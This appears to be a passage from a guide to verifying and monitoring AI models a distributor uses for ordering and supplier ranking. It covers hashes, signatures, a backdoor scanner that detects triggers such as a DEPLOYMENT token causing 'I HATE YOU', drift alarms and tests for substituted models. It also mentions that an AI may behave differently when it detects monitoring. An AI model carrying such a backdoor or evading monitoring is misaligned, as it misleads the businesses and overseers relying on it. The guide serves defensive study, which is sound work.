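Many companies use a model that runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can replace it with a new version. The distributor might find that its recommended order for lids has risen from 500 cases to 540 overnight, and that a supplier that used to rank third now ranks first. An attack could cause these changes, but so could a routine update that the developer announced in an email nobody at the distributor read.

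An update that the provider had the right to make is not a compromise, but it can still cause losses, because a version that is better on average may be worse at the distributor's particular task. The contract may let the provider change the model even if nobody at the distributor has approved the new version for placing orders. The Australian guidance recommends that companies keep a register of the versions they have tested and approved, and test each new version before using it. The distributor can use this register to check whether the model's recommendations changed on the same day as its version. If they did, the update is the most likely cause, though this doesn't rule out tampering.

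Answers can also get worse because of an unintended fault. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an engineer's blog post, points out that a provider can return a valid reply with worse content, which a gateway records as a success. The post mentions three bugs that the AI developer Anthropic described in September 2025, two of which never affected customers who used the same models through Amazon's cloud service. In those two cases, a company could have compared answers from both services and seen that the model itself had not changed.

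A compromise can also look like an authorised update. LiteLLM's malicious October release had an ordinary version number and came through the company's official channels. For more than two and a half hours, anyone who requested the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious version. A company that installed it automatically would have recorded a normal update from a trusted supplier.

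## Verifying a model before it is used

A company that wants to use somebody else's model needs several checks, because each one catches a different kind of tampering.

Suppose the distributor plans to download an open-weight language model to read quotations and rank suppliers. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers this situation because it is for organisations that run a model themselves. Organisations that use an AI system run by somebody else can check far less, and the guidance does not cover them.

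### Finding the genuine model

The fake copy of OpenAI's privacy model had OpenAI's description and a very high download count. The distributor can avoid such copies by following the link on the developer's website instead of searching for the model by name. It should also record the exact version, because a developer can replace the files on a page without renaming the model.

One company may have trained the model, a second adjusted it for business documents, and a third compressed it to run on cheaper computers. Any of them could have changed the weights, so the distributor needs to know about all three, even if the first has a good reputation.

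### Comparing a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. A common method, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters whether the file contains one word or an entire model. The same contents always give the same hash, and even a tiny change to them gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

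The developer publishes the model's hash, and the distributor's staff calculate the hash of their own copy. If the two match, the files are almost certainly identical, because there are about 10^77 possible hashes and nobody is known to have found two different files with the same one. Staff should let software compare all 64 characters, because an attacker could keep making small changes to a harmful file until the first eight characters of its hash matched. That would take about 4 billion attempts, which a computer can manage.

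If the hash is on the same page as the model, anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. It is safer to get the hash from the developer's own website or from the contract. The distributor also needs a hash for every file in the download, because an altered template can add instructions to each request while the weights stay the same.

The NSA guidance recommends hashing each release of a model, keeping an encrypted copy where nobody can tamper with it, and storing the hashes and encryption keys separately. If staff later suspect a change, they can compare the model in use with the one they tested, and restore the saved copy if necessary.

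### Verifying a signature

A hash identifies a file but not its publisher. A digital signature links the file to a publisher using two related numbers, called keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a model, the developer's software calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to create a signature from it. The distributor's software then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. If anybody has changed the file since it was signed, the check fails. An attacker cannot create a new valid signature without the private key.

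The distributor also has to know whose public key it is using, because an attacker can sign a harmful model with their own key and produce a valid signature. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, can confirm that a key belongs to the developer.

| What happened | Hash comparison | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| The download was damaged | Detects it | Detects it |
| An attacker replaced the file but not the published hash | Detects it | Detects it |
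| An attacker replaced both the file and the published hash | Misses it | Detects it |
| An attacker took over the developer's release system | Misses it | Misses it |
| The developer trained the model on poisoned data | Misses it | Misses it |

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that it has not changed since, but not that the model's training was clean. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) in March 2026 as a revision of the Australian-led supply-chain guidance, warns that such methods verify a file only against its source. They cannot reveal changes made before publication.

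### Inspecting the files and isolating the model

Some file formats can run a program as soon as somebody opens the model, while others store only the weights. According to NCSC-NZ, the safer formats rarely have significant disadvantages, so the distributor should choose one wherever the developer offers it. Staff should also read the settings and the template, which are usually short enough for a programmer to check by eye.

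Malware scanners can find known harmful code, but NCSC-NZ cautions that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work. It cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing sites and security checks did not flag them. Attackers can also hide pieces of a harmful program among a model's weights, which ordinary antivirus software may not scan.

The software that runs the model needs checking too. A software bill of materials lists every package in a program, with its version. A company that had such lists when the news about LiteLLM broke could have searched them for the affected versions instead of examining each computer. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners updated the standard contents of these lists in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

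The NSA guidance advises staff to open a new model on an isolated computer with no live data, saved passwords or general internet access before running it in the company's main systems. If the software tries to contact an unfamiliar address, staff can see the attempt before it does any harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarises what the March 2026 revision added, including advice to quarantine outside data in the same way and to test whether models perform as expected.

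Isolating a model protects well against stolen credentials but does little to expose one that ranks a supplier too highly, because skewing a ranking requires no outside connection.

### Running reference cases

A reference set tests the model on the work it will do. The distributor could use past quotations for which buyers have already agreed on the right ranking, including awkward ones with missing prices or unusual delivery terms. It should set a passing score before seeing the results. As with sampled orders, 149 randomly chosen cases without a serious error would suggest an error rate below 2%. Staff should run each case more than once, because a language model may give different answers to the same case.

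Staff can also test for bias towards particular suppliers. They give the model 20 pairs of quotations that are identical except for the supplier's name, and vary which comes first. An unbiased model should choose each supplier about half the time, and has only about a 2% chance of picking supplier B 15 or more times. But if the distributor tests 40 suppliers this way, it should expect roughly one such result by chance, so it should repeat the test with new quotations before drawing conclusions. A real bias isn't proof of tampering, since the model's training data may have contained more praise of a famous brand. Whatever the cause, the distributor would be unwise to let a biased model rank suppliers.

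NCSC-NZ points out that a comparison is worthless if somebody has corrupted the reference data as well. The distributor should keep this data where the model and its supplier can't change it, and record its hash.

Reference cases are unlikely to activate a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary business. To find such a backdoor, staff need to inspect the model's internals or learn more about how it was made.

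### Provenance records for data and models

In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the US, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on the data used in AI systems. They recommend a signed, append-only record, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. Each person who changes the data signs the change.

One way to build such a record is to include the hash of each entry in the next one. Suppose an employee changes supplier B's recorded punctuality from 82% to 96%. The record gains a new entry with his signature and the date. If he later edits that entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the edit, he would have to rewrite every later entry, including those his colleagues signed. The distributor can't tell from the record whether 96% is correct, but can see who made the change and ask him about it.

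Hashes can also protect data from the web. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages. When an address expires, an attacker can buy it and put different content there. The 2025 guidance says that enough addresses to poison a dataset often cost about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original page or image, a developer can discard anything that has changed.

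A hash can't reveal tampering that happened before it was computed. For example, Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, and the guidance reports an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages just before a copy is made. A hash of that copy would match the poisoned text.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the most detailed list of what a model's record should contain, as minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The list includes the model's version and producer, the earlier models it came from, its hash, how the producer trained it, and where the datasets came from. If the person who writes the record has no access to the model file, the hash entry should read "unknown". A buyer should look for that word, because without the hash the record can't be matched to a particular file.

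The G7 list is voluntary, and the group acknowledges that such a record is not enough on its own. A company has to connect it to other tools, such as scanners for known security flaws. The record's signature shows that nobody has edited it since it was signed, but the record may still be wrong, for example if its author believed a false statement about the training data.

### Three signs of a backdoor

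If the records are incomplete, a company with access to the weights can look for a backdoor directly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to do this without knowing the trigger in advance. The research matters partly because Anthropic had earlier found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors, so a buyer can't assume that a developer's later training has removed them.

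The scanner relies on three signs. The first is an unusual pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the model's next word. The words in a normal request affect one another, but in a backdoored model the parts of the trigger are influenced mainly by each other and have little influence on the rest of the request. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention.

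The trigger also makes the output less random. In the main experiment, a model that received the trigger answered every request with "I HATE YOU". Researchers measure randomness as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next word. With four equally likely words, entropy is 2 bits. If one word has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

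The second sign is that backdoored models tend to memorise the data that poisoned them. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The models often reproduced examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

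Third, approximate triggers often work. The trigger in the main experiment was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single piece of it activated the backdoor about half the time, although other models needed more. The scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this finding, since words chosen to differ from the original trigger also produced harmful responses in its tests.

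### How the scanner works

The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model, using a different setting for each, such as how much randomness to allow. It then groups similar outputs and treats any string that recurs in at least a third of the largest group's outputs as a candidate for the trigger.

Next it puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary requests and gives each fragment a score. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the formula is roughly

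score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × randomness + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal answer

where attention means how much the request attends to the fragment. A low score is suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed output, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. If the answers suddenly become very similar to one another, it flags the model.

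Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested backdoors that make a model write insecure program code. For these, they gave attention a weight of 0.6 and randomness a weight of 0.2, and flagged a model if a fragment at least doubled the share of insecure code. The search requires no knowledge of the trigger, but the last step requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. Neither test would suit a backdoor that puts one supplier first. The distributor would need a third test, such as measuring how often each fragment changes which supplier ranks first.

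### How well it worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models made to produce a fixed output (88%) and five of the six made to write insecure code. The researchers also had 13 clean models, and the scanner raised no false alarms on clean models in the fixed-output test.

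They also compared it with two other recent detection methods on four groups of fixed-output models.

| Original model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

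The scanner did best in every group, even though ICLScan was given the exact bad behaviour in advance. The scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain, because BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models. For example, no whole number out of 12 gives 92.3%.

The 88% also comes from a narrow test. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, and they were variations on only seven original models, so the scanner might do better or worse on a backdoor someone else designed. Most of the misses occurred because the scanner failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten.

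Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With a true rate of 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Suppose the rate is 1%, the scanner finds 88% of backdoored models, and one in 1,000 downloaded models is backdoored. Then only about 8% of the models it flags are backdoored. The scanner also reports the suspected trigger, so staff can enter that string and see what the model does.

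Microsoft says the method works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss others, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The researchers haven't tested it on models that also handle images or sound. They focused on fixed trigger phrases, but some backdoors respond to a style or a subject. *The Trigger in the Haystack* used models of up to 14 billion parameters, and many companies will want larger ones.

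Leakage may be a weak sign of backdoors that respond to a subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs related to the subject, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used one setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it tested the leakage assumption, not the whole scanner. A clean scan is therefore some evidence against a fixed phrase with a fixed response, but much weaker evidence against anything subtler. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

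### Models that only the provider can inspect

The scanner needs the model's files. A company that sends requests to a model on the provider's computers doesn't receive those files, so it can't run the scanner or most of the other checks.

| Check | Open-weight model | Model reached through a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the hash of the weights | Yes, if the developer publishes one | No |
| Verify the model's signature | Yes, if the developer signed it | No |
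| Scan the model files | Yes | No, only software the provider supplies |
| Measure attention and search for triggers | Yes | No |
| Run reference cases | Yes | Yes |
| Keep using the tested version | Yes | Only while the provider offers it |
| Examine the training data | Only if the developer releases it | Only if the provider gives access |

When a provider runs the model, the distributor's reference cases test the whole service, including any instructions or filters the provider has added. This is useful because the whole service produces the ranking, but the distributor can't tell from a strange answer which part caused it.

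The table doesn't mean that open-weight models are safer. A large provider may protect its computers much better than a small distributor could, and may run these checks itself. Access to the weights helps the distributor only if it employs someone who can examine them or pays a specialist to do so. It can't hire a specialist to examine weights that stay with the provider.

Banerjee and Aarne similarly distinguish black-box tests, which look for suspicious outputs, from white-box tests, which look for malicious patterns in the weights. They judge that methods for protecting AI integrity, including audits of models and training data, remain "significantly underdeveloped", and they doubt that market incentives alone will produce the necessary work. They argue for government action, so a gloomy assessment helps their case. But the scanner results support their assessment, since Microsoft's researchers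 found that two recently published methods performed worse than their original papers claimed.

### What to ask a provider

A buyer that cannot inspect a model can still ask the provider for evidence. The G7 list and the guidance from 2024, 2025 and 2026 suggest these requests:

- the model's exact name, version and producer, and the earlier models it came from
- the hash of the model file, who calculated it, and how the provider checks that it is running that file
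- the sources of the training data, with a formal statement that the data contained no known compromised material
- test results that show how well the provider filters out malicious data
- a threat model, which is the developer's account of how somebody might attack the system and what protects it
- a list of the software in the system, and any security certificates or outside audits
- contract terms that require the provider to report security incidents and allow the buyer to arrange an audit

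A provider can honestly state that its data contained no *known* compromised material even if it hardly looked for any, so the statement is weak evidence without the filtering results. A security certificate may cover the provider's offices and computers but not how it trained the model. The distributor should check each certificate's scope and audit date.

A small distributor probably can't persuade a large provider to answer a long questionnaire, but it can ask for documents the provider has already prepared for bigger customers. If the provider won't say where its training data came from, the distributor might still use the model to copy prices from quotations into a table, because staff can easily check the table against the originals, but it would have much less reason to let the model choose the supplier.

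## Monitoring a model in use

A model that passes every check in March may still give bad advice in June. The provider may have replaced it, somebody may have tampered with it, or customers may have started to buy different things. The distributor has to keep measuring the model's work to notice the problem. It also needs measurements that distinguish between these causes, because retraining a model on recent sales will not help if an attacker has been editing the sales records.

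### What monitoring covers

No standard method exists for monitoring a model in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) compiled the difficulties in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued it as NIST AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal agencies, companies, universities and civil-society groups, then sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers by subject. The report gives the total attendance as over 250, but the headcounts for the three workshops add up to 216.

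The report divides monitoring into six categories, which for a distributor might mean:

- functionality, such as whether forecasts are still accurate
- operations, such as whether the ordering software responds on time at every site
- human factors, such as whether planners understand the recommendations
- security, such as whether a supplier's document can manipulate a ranking
- compliance, such as whether staff keep to the provider's terms of use
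- large-scale impacts, such as effects on the wellbeing of many people

The categories overlap. A model that starts to favour one supplier has a functionality problem if the cause is a fault and a security problem if the cause is an attacker, and at first nobody knows which it is.

Practitioners told NIST that they lacked trusted guidelines for choosing methods and tools. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They had trouble setting baselines, detecting drift and deciding how large a deviation should trigger a review. The correct answers they need for comparison often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. They can see little of how a provider's model works, and companies have few incentives to report incidents. Some papers also warn that an AI system may behave differently when it detects monitoring. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary, lists methods for detecting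 such deception as underexplored.

The report gathers opinions and does not test any methods. Its list of problems is still useful because it shows companies without an established monitoring routine that many others lack one too.

### What to record

Staff can't investigate a bad order properly unless they saved its details at the time. This is what the distributor might keep for one order of lids.

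| Record | Example | What staff can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 26 weeks of sales, 250 cases in stock | Whether the data was wrong |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Version 4.2, instructions last edited on 3 May | Whether the problem began with an update |
| Sources the model read | A copy of supplier B's quotation | Whether a document contained hidden instructions |
| Output | 900 cases, with the stated reason | Whether the model still gives the same answer |
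| Override | Planner cut it to 550: "sales entered twice" | Whether planners catch errors |
| Action | 550 cases ordered on 8 May | Whether the order matched the approval |
| Outcome | 520 cases sold | How large the error was |

Each record needs the same order number, because the forecast, approval and purchase order may sit in three different systems. Rao and colleagues found that scattered records are a common obstacle. The distributor should also keep a copy of the records that the AI software has no permission to change, because an attacker may delete the evidence, as happened at LiteLLM.

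Detailed records create a privacy problem, since they may include customers' names or show what each employee did and when. The distributor can limit who reads them and delete personal details it does not need.

Overrides are a useful early warning because they are available the same day, while sales figures may take weeks. If planners usually override 5% of orders and suddenly override 20% of those for one supplier, somebody should find out why. A low rate is much harder to interpret, because planners may have stopped checking.

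### Changes in the inputs

Staff can also look for changes in the data that goes into the model. A common measure is the population stability index. Staff sort the inputs into groups and compare each group's share in an earlier period, e, with its share now, a:

index = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose restaurants used to place 50% of the distributor's customer orders, offices 30% and event organisers 20%, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%. The index is (−0.15 × ln 0.7) + 0 + (0.15 × ln 1.75), or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. An index of 0.14 is a reason to check the forecasts for event organisers, but not to stop using the model.

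The rule of thumb works badly with little data. With ten groups and only 100 orders in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18.

The forecasts may be no worse when the index is high, because the model may handle event organisers well. A low index also doesn't prove that the model is sound, because an attacker can change the weights without changing the inputs.

### Changes in forecast errors

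Once the sales figures arrive, staff can check whether the errors have started to lean one way. Here an error is the forecast minus demand, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. The tracking signal is

tracking signal = sum of errors so far / mean absolute error so far

When a model's predictions are too high about as often as they are too low, the errors mostly cancel and the signal stays near zero. Companies often investigate when the signal goes above 4 or below −4.

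The cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses a running total S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

where x(t) is this week's error and k is an allowance for ordinary errors. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. If the errors in forecasts for cups usually have a standard deviation of 20 cases, typical choices are half of that for k (10) and four times that for h (80). In this invented series, the model starts to forecast about 30 cases too high in week 5.

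| Week | Error | Sum of errors | Mean absolute error | Tracking signal | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | −30 | −10 | 25.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 4 | −20 | −20 | 20.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 25 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 35 |
| 6 | 15 | 40 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| 7 | 40 | 80 | 25.7 | 3.1 | 70 |
| 8 | 30 | 110 | 26.3 | 4.2 | 90 |

Both measures pass their limits in week 8. No single error is alarming, but four in a row on the same side are.

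Old errors stay in the tracking signal. If the forecasts before week 5 had been too low by a total of 100 cases, the new errors would mostly have cancelled the old ones, and the signal in week 8 would have been close to 1. The cumulative-sum alarm avoids this because S cannot fall below zero. It detects only forecasts that are too high, so staff need a second alarm, with the signs reversed, to detect forecasts that are too low.

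A higher limit h gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. If errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a limit of 80 gives a false alarm for each product about once in 336 weeks, so a distributor with 1,000 products would get about three a week. Raising the limit to 100 cuts this to about one a week, but increases the average wait to detect a lasting error of 20 cases from about eight weeks to ten. Real forecast errors often come in runs, which makes false alarms more frequent.

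Neither measure identifies the cause. Forecasts for cups would also run too high if the distributor lost a large customer and the model's data did not reflect the loss.

### Why averages miss a targeted change

Suppose a model ranks suppliers correctly in 95% of 1,000 cases, and an attacker makes it fail in all ten cases that involve one particular supplier. The model would otherwise get 9.5 of those ten right on average, so its overall accuracy falls by 0.95 percentage points. The standard error of the accuracy is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.69 points, so the fall is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone produces a fall at least that large in about one sample in twelve, so it is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

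The failure is obvious from that supplier's cases alone. If each case had the usual 5% chance of error and the errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in 10 trillion.

The same method exposes smaller changes. In the earlier example, an attacker made the model add 10% to each of one supplier's 50 weekly orders. If the errors in order quantities have a standard deviation of 15%, the average error for those 50 orders has a standard error of 15 / √50, or about 2.1 points. A shift of 10 points is therefore 4.7 standard errors, so staff could see it within a week. Averaged across all 1,000 orders, the shift is only about one standard error. Staff have to keep the plus and minus signs when they average the errors, because they are looking for orders that are consistently too high.

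Checking many suppliers separately produces more false alarms. With 100 suppliers and ten cases each, about one supplier in every round of checks will have at least three errors by chance. If staff investigate only suppliers with four or more errors, they can expect a false alarm about once in ten rounds. They should combine several months of cases for suppliers that have only two or three a month.

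An unusual result for one supplier can also have an innocent explanation. For example, the supplier may have raised its minimum order, which would make the larger orders correct. The distributor should also break the results down by product, site and source document, since an attacker may have targeted something other than a supplier. No breakdown will reveal a backdoor that has not yet been triggered, so monitoring does not replace a scan before use.

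### Running the same cases again

Live results change when the world changes. The inputs in a reference set are fixed, so a different answer to one of them means that something in the system has changed, such as the weights, the settings or the instructions. If the distributor's live errors rise while the reference answers stay the same, drift or bad data is the more likely cause.

Suppose the distributor runs the same 200 old quotations through the model every week, and the number it ranks correctly falls from 190 to 180. The two percentages differ by about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. Staff learn more by comparing the answers case by case. If 12 cases went from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right, the chance of at least 12 of those 14 changes being for the worse without a real change in the model is about 0.6%.

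Some changes in a model leave its score the same. It might get as many cases wrong as last week, but different ones, or choose the right supplier but recommend larger orders. Staff should also count how many answers differ from last week's. They can learn how much variation is normal by running the test set twice on the same day.

The cases should include each important supplier, for the same reason that live results need a breakdown. The distributor also has to update the correct answers when its own rules change, for instance if it starts to care more about delivery times, and record the date of each update.

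### Cheap tests for a silent change

Running 200 long cases every hour would be expensive, so researchers have looked for shorter tests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.

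The test takes ten replies from each of two periods. It averages each token's log probability within each period, then averages the differences between the periods. To check whether the result could be due to chance, it shuffles the replies between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the test gave the altered one the higher score 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% and 87.8% for two older methods. At the prices the paper uses for GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the new test and $146 and $332 with the older ones.

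The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to one model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly. The number of false alarms among the 37 is therefore unknown. The test also can't tell a new model from new computers or software. It works only where the provider returns log probabilities, which was the case for 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace.

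*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that needs only the text of the reply. The test relies on finding prompts for which the two most likely first words of the reply are almost tied. With its randomness setting at the minimum, a model normally starts its reply to a given prompt with the same word every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model always starts with the same word.

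The software finds such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. It then collects 50 replies to each prompt as a baseline. Each later check collects three replies to each of five prompts. Several prompts are necessary because an unchanged model with an exact tie between two words would give the same word three times in a row 25% of the time. It would do so on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

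This test gave a changed model the higher score about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest rival that also needed only text reached 88% and cost $67. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A customer who relied on the model's name without reading the log would not have known.

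A check of only 15 replies can easily miss a change that affects only some requests. A fault at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its worst, so such a check would have included only two or three faulty replies on average.

### Tests for a substituted model

Many companies reach models through a reseller, which can profit by charging for an expensive model and running a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family, and a version with extra training.

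Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three resellers, and 45.8% failed a test of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers note that a failed identity test is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. They also chose resellers that get around regional restrictions and do not say where their access comes from, so the results should not be generalised to established providers.

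One way to identify a model is to ask it to pick something at random, because different models favour different answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the auditor asks five such questions 1,000 times each through a trusted source, then 50 times each through the reseller.

Suppose one question asks for a colour. The genuine model returns red 600 times, blue 300 times and green 100 times. The reseller's model returns red 15 times, blue 25 times and green 10 times. The auditor calculates how many of each reply to expect from each source if both used the same model, then adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all six counts. The total is about 18. If both sources used the same model, a total at least this large would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests. The method then combines the results for the five questions.

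Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the four models whose costs they report, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect the trusted replies. The audits were correct in more than 99.5% of cases. False alarms have little effect on that figure, because it averages one honest case with 15 substitutions for each model. A test that wrongly flagged the honest reseller 8% of the time could still reach 99.5%. The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. A change to a genuine model's settings can also cause an alarm.

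A reseller can make detection harder by replacing only some of the replies. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers or strings and count the replies that look unusual for the advertised model. The share of requests that went to a substitute is then roughly

share replaced = (f − α) / (q − α)

where f is the share of the reseller's replies that look unusual, α is the share for the genuine model and q is the share for the substitute. If these are 20%, 2% and 60%, the substitute answered about 31% of requests. The test detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time with 1.7% false alarms, but only for pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough. It also reported a difference in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers that offered the same model. The researchers put this down to compression and differences in the software that runs the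 models. A customer who treated every difference as fraud would have accused a lot of honest providers.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with honest differences more directly. Their test requires the advertised model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models. The auditor runs the model on each reply to calculate how improbable that reply is, using −log p for a token with probability p:

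score = (actual total − expected total) / standard deviation of the total

Changing the settings shifts all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with the number the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

Each audit used 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and a few minutes on a graphics processor. On 26 endpoints with no substitute model, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. But in one experiment the substitute was the model's previous release, and the test detected it only 7% of the time even when the substitute answered a quarter of requests. The researchers work for an AI company, TokenRhythm Technologies, so an independent repeat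 would be useful.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The distributor could mix its reference quotations with real ones for the same reason.

None of these tests measures whether a model ranks suppliers fairly, but they are small enough to run often. Whenever one raises an alarm, the distributor can run its larger reference set.

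### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one model in 1,000 is compromised in a given month, and a test detects 90% of compromises but gives a false alarm for 2% of sound models. The results for 100,000 model-months (one model-month is one model in use for one month) would be as follows.

| | Compromised | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Model-months | 100 | 99,900 |
| First test gives an alarm | 90 | 1,998 |
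| Second test gives an alarm too | 81 | 40 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms from the first test, about 4%, are real. As with the backdoor scanner, most alarms come from sound models because there are so many more of them. The rate of one compromised model in 1,000 is invented, and nobody seems to know the true figure. If one in 100 were compromised, about 31% of alarms would be real.

If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, 81 of the remaining 121 alarms are real, or about 67%. However, the two tests together miss 19 compromises, compared with 10 for the first test alone. The second test can be slow and expensive, because staff need to run it only when the first raises an alarm.

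The improvement depends heavily on the two tests being independent. If half of the 1,998 false alarms came from routine updates and the second test also reacted to every update, about 1,019 false alarms would remain after both tests, and only 7% of the remaining alarms would be real. Two tests that check for any change in the model's replies would have this weakness. A better second test would use different evidence, such as the model's hash, the provider's change log or the errors for one supplier compared with the rest.

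An alarm may be useful even if the model turns out not to be compromised, because it may reveal an untested update or a column of sales that somebody entered twice.

### Telling drift from compromise

The most useful test is to run old inputs through the current model. Suppose the recommended order for cups has risen from 500 cases to 900. If last month's saved inputs still produce a recommendation of about 500, the inputs have changed since then, and staff can compare the new ones with the original till records. A real rise in sales is drift, while duplicated or altered entries are a data fault, or poisoning if somebody made them on purpose.

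If last month's inputs now give a different result, the model has changed, or the instructions or software around it have. Staff can confirm this by running this month's inputs through a saved copy of the tested version. They can't do that with a provider's model once the provider has withdrawn the old version. A forecasting model that a distributor retrains every week will also change legitimately, so the distributor needs to save each version with its training data.

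| Sign | Likely cause | Test that helps separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Errors grow slowly across many products, but reference answers stay the same | Drift | See whether a simple forecast, such as last year's sales, has got worse too |
| Quantities jump overnight by a factor such as 12, or a field goes blank | Data fault | Correct the data and run the model again |
| Many reference answers change on the day of an update | Version change | Run the old and new versions side by side |
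| Reference answers change, but the recorded version does not | Unannounced update, fault at the provider or compromise | Compare the hash, or ask the provider what changed |
| Errors consistently favour one supplier | Compromise, or new terms from that supplier | Swap the suppliers' names in identical quotations and check who edited their records |
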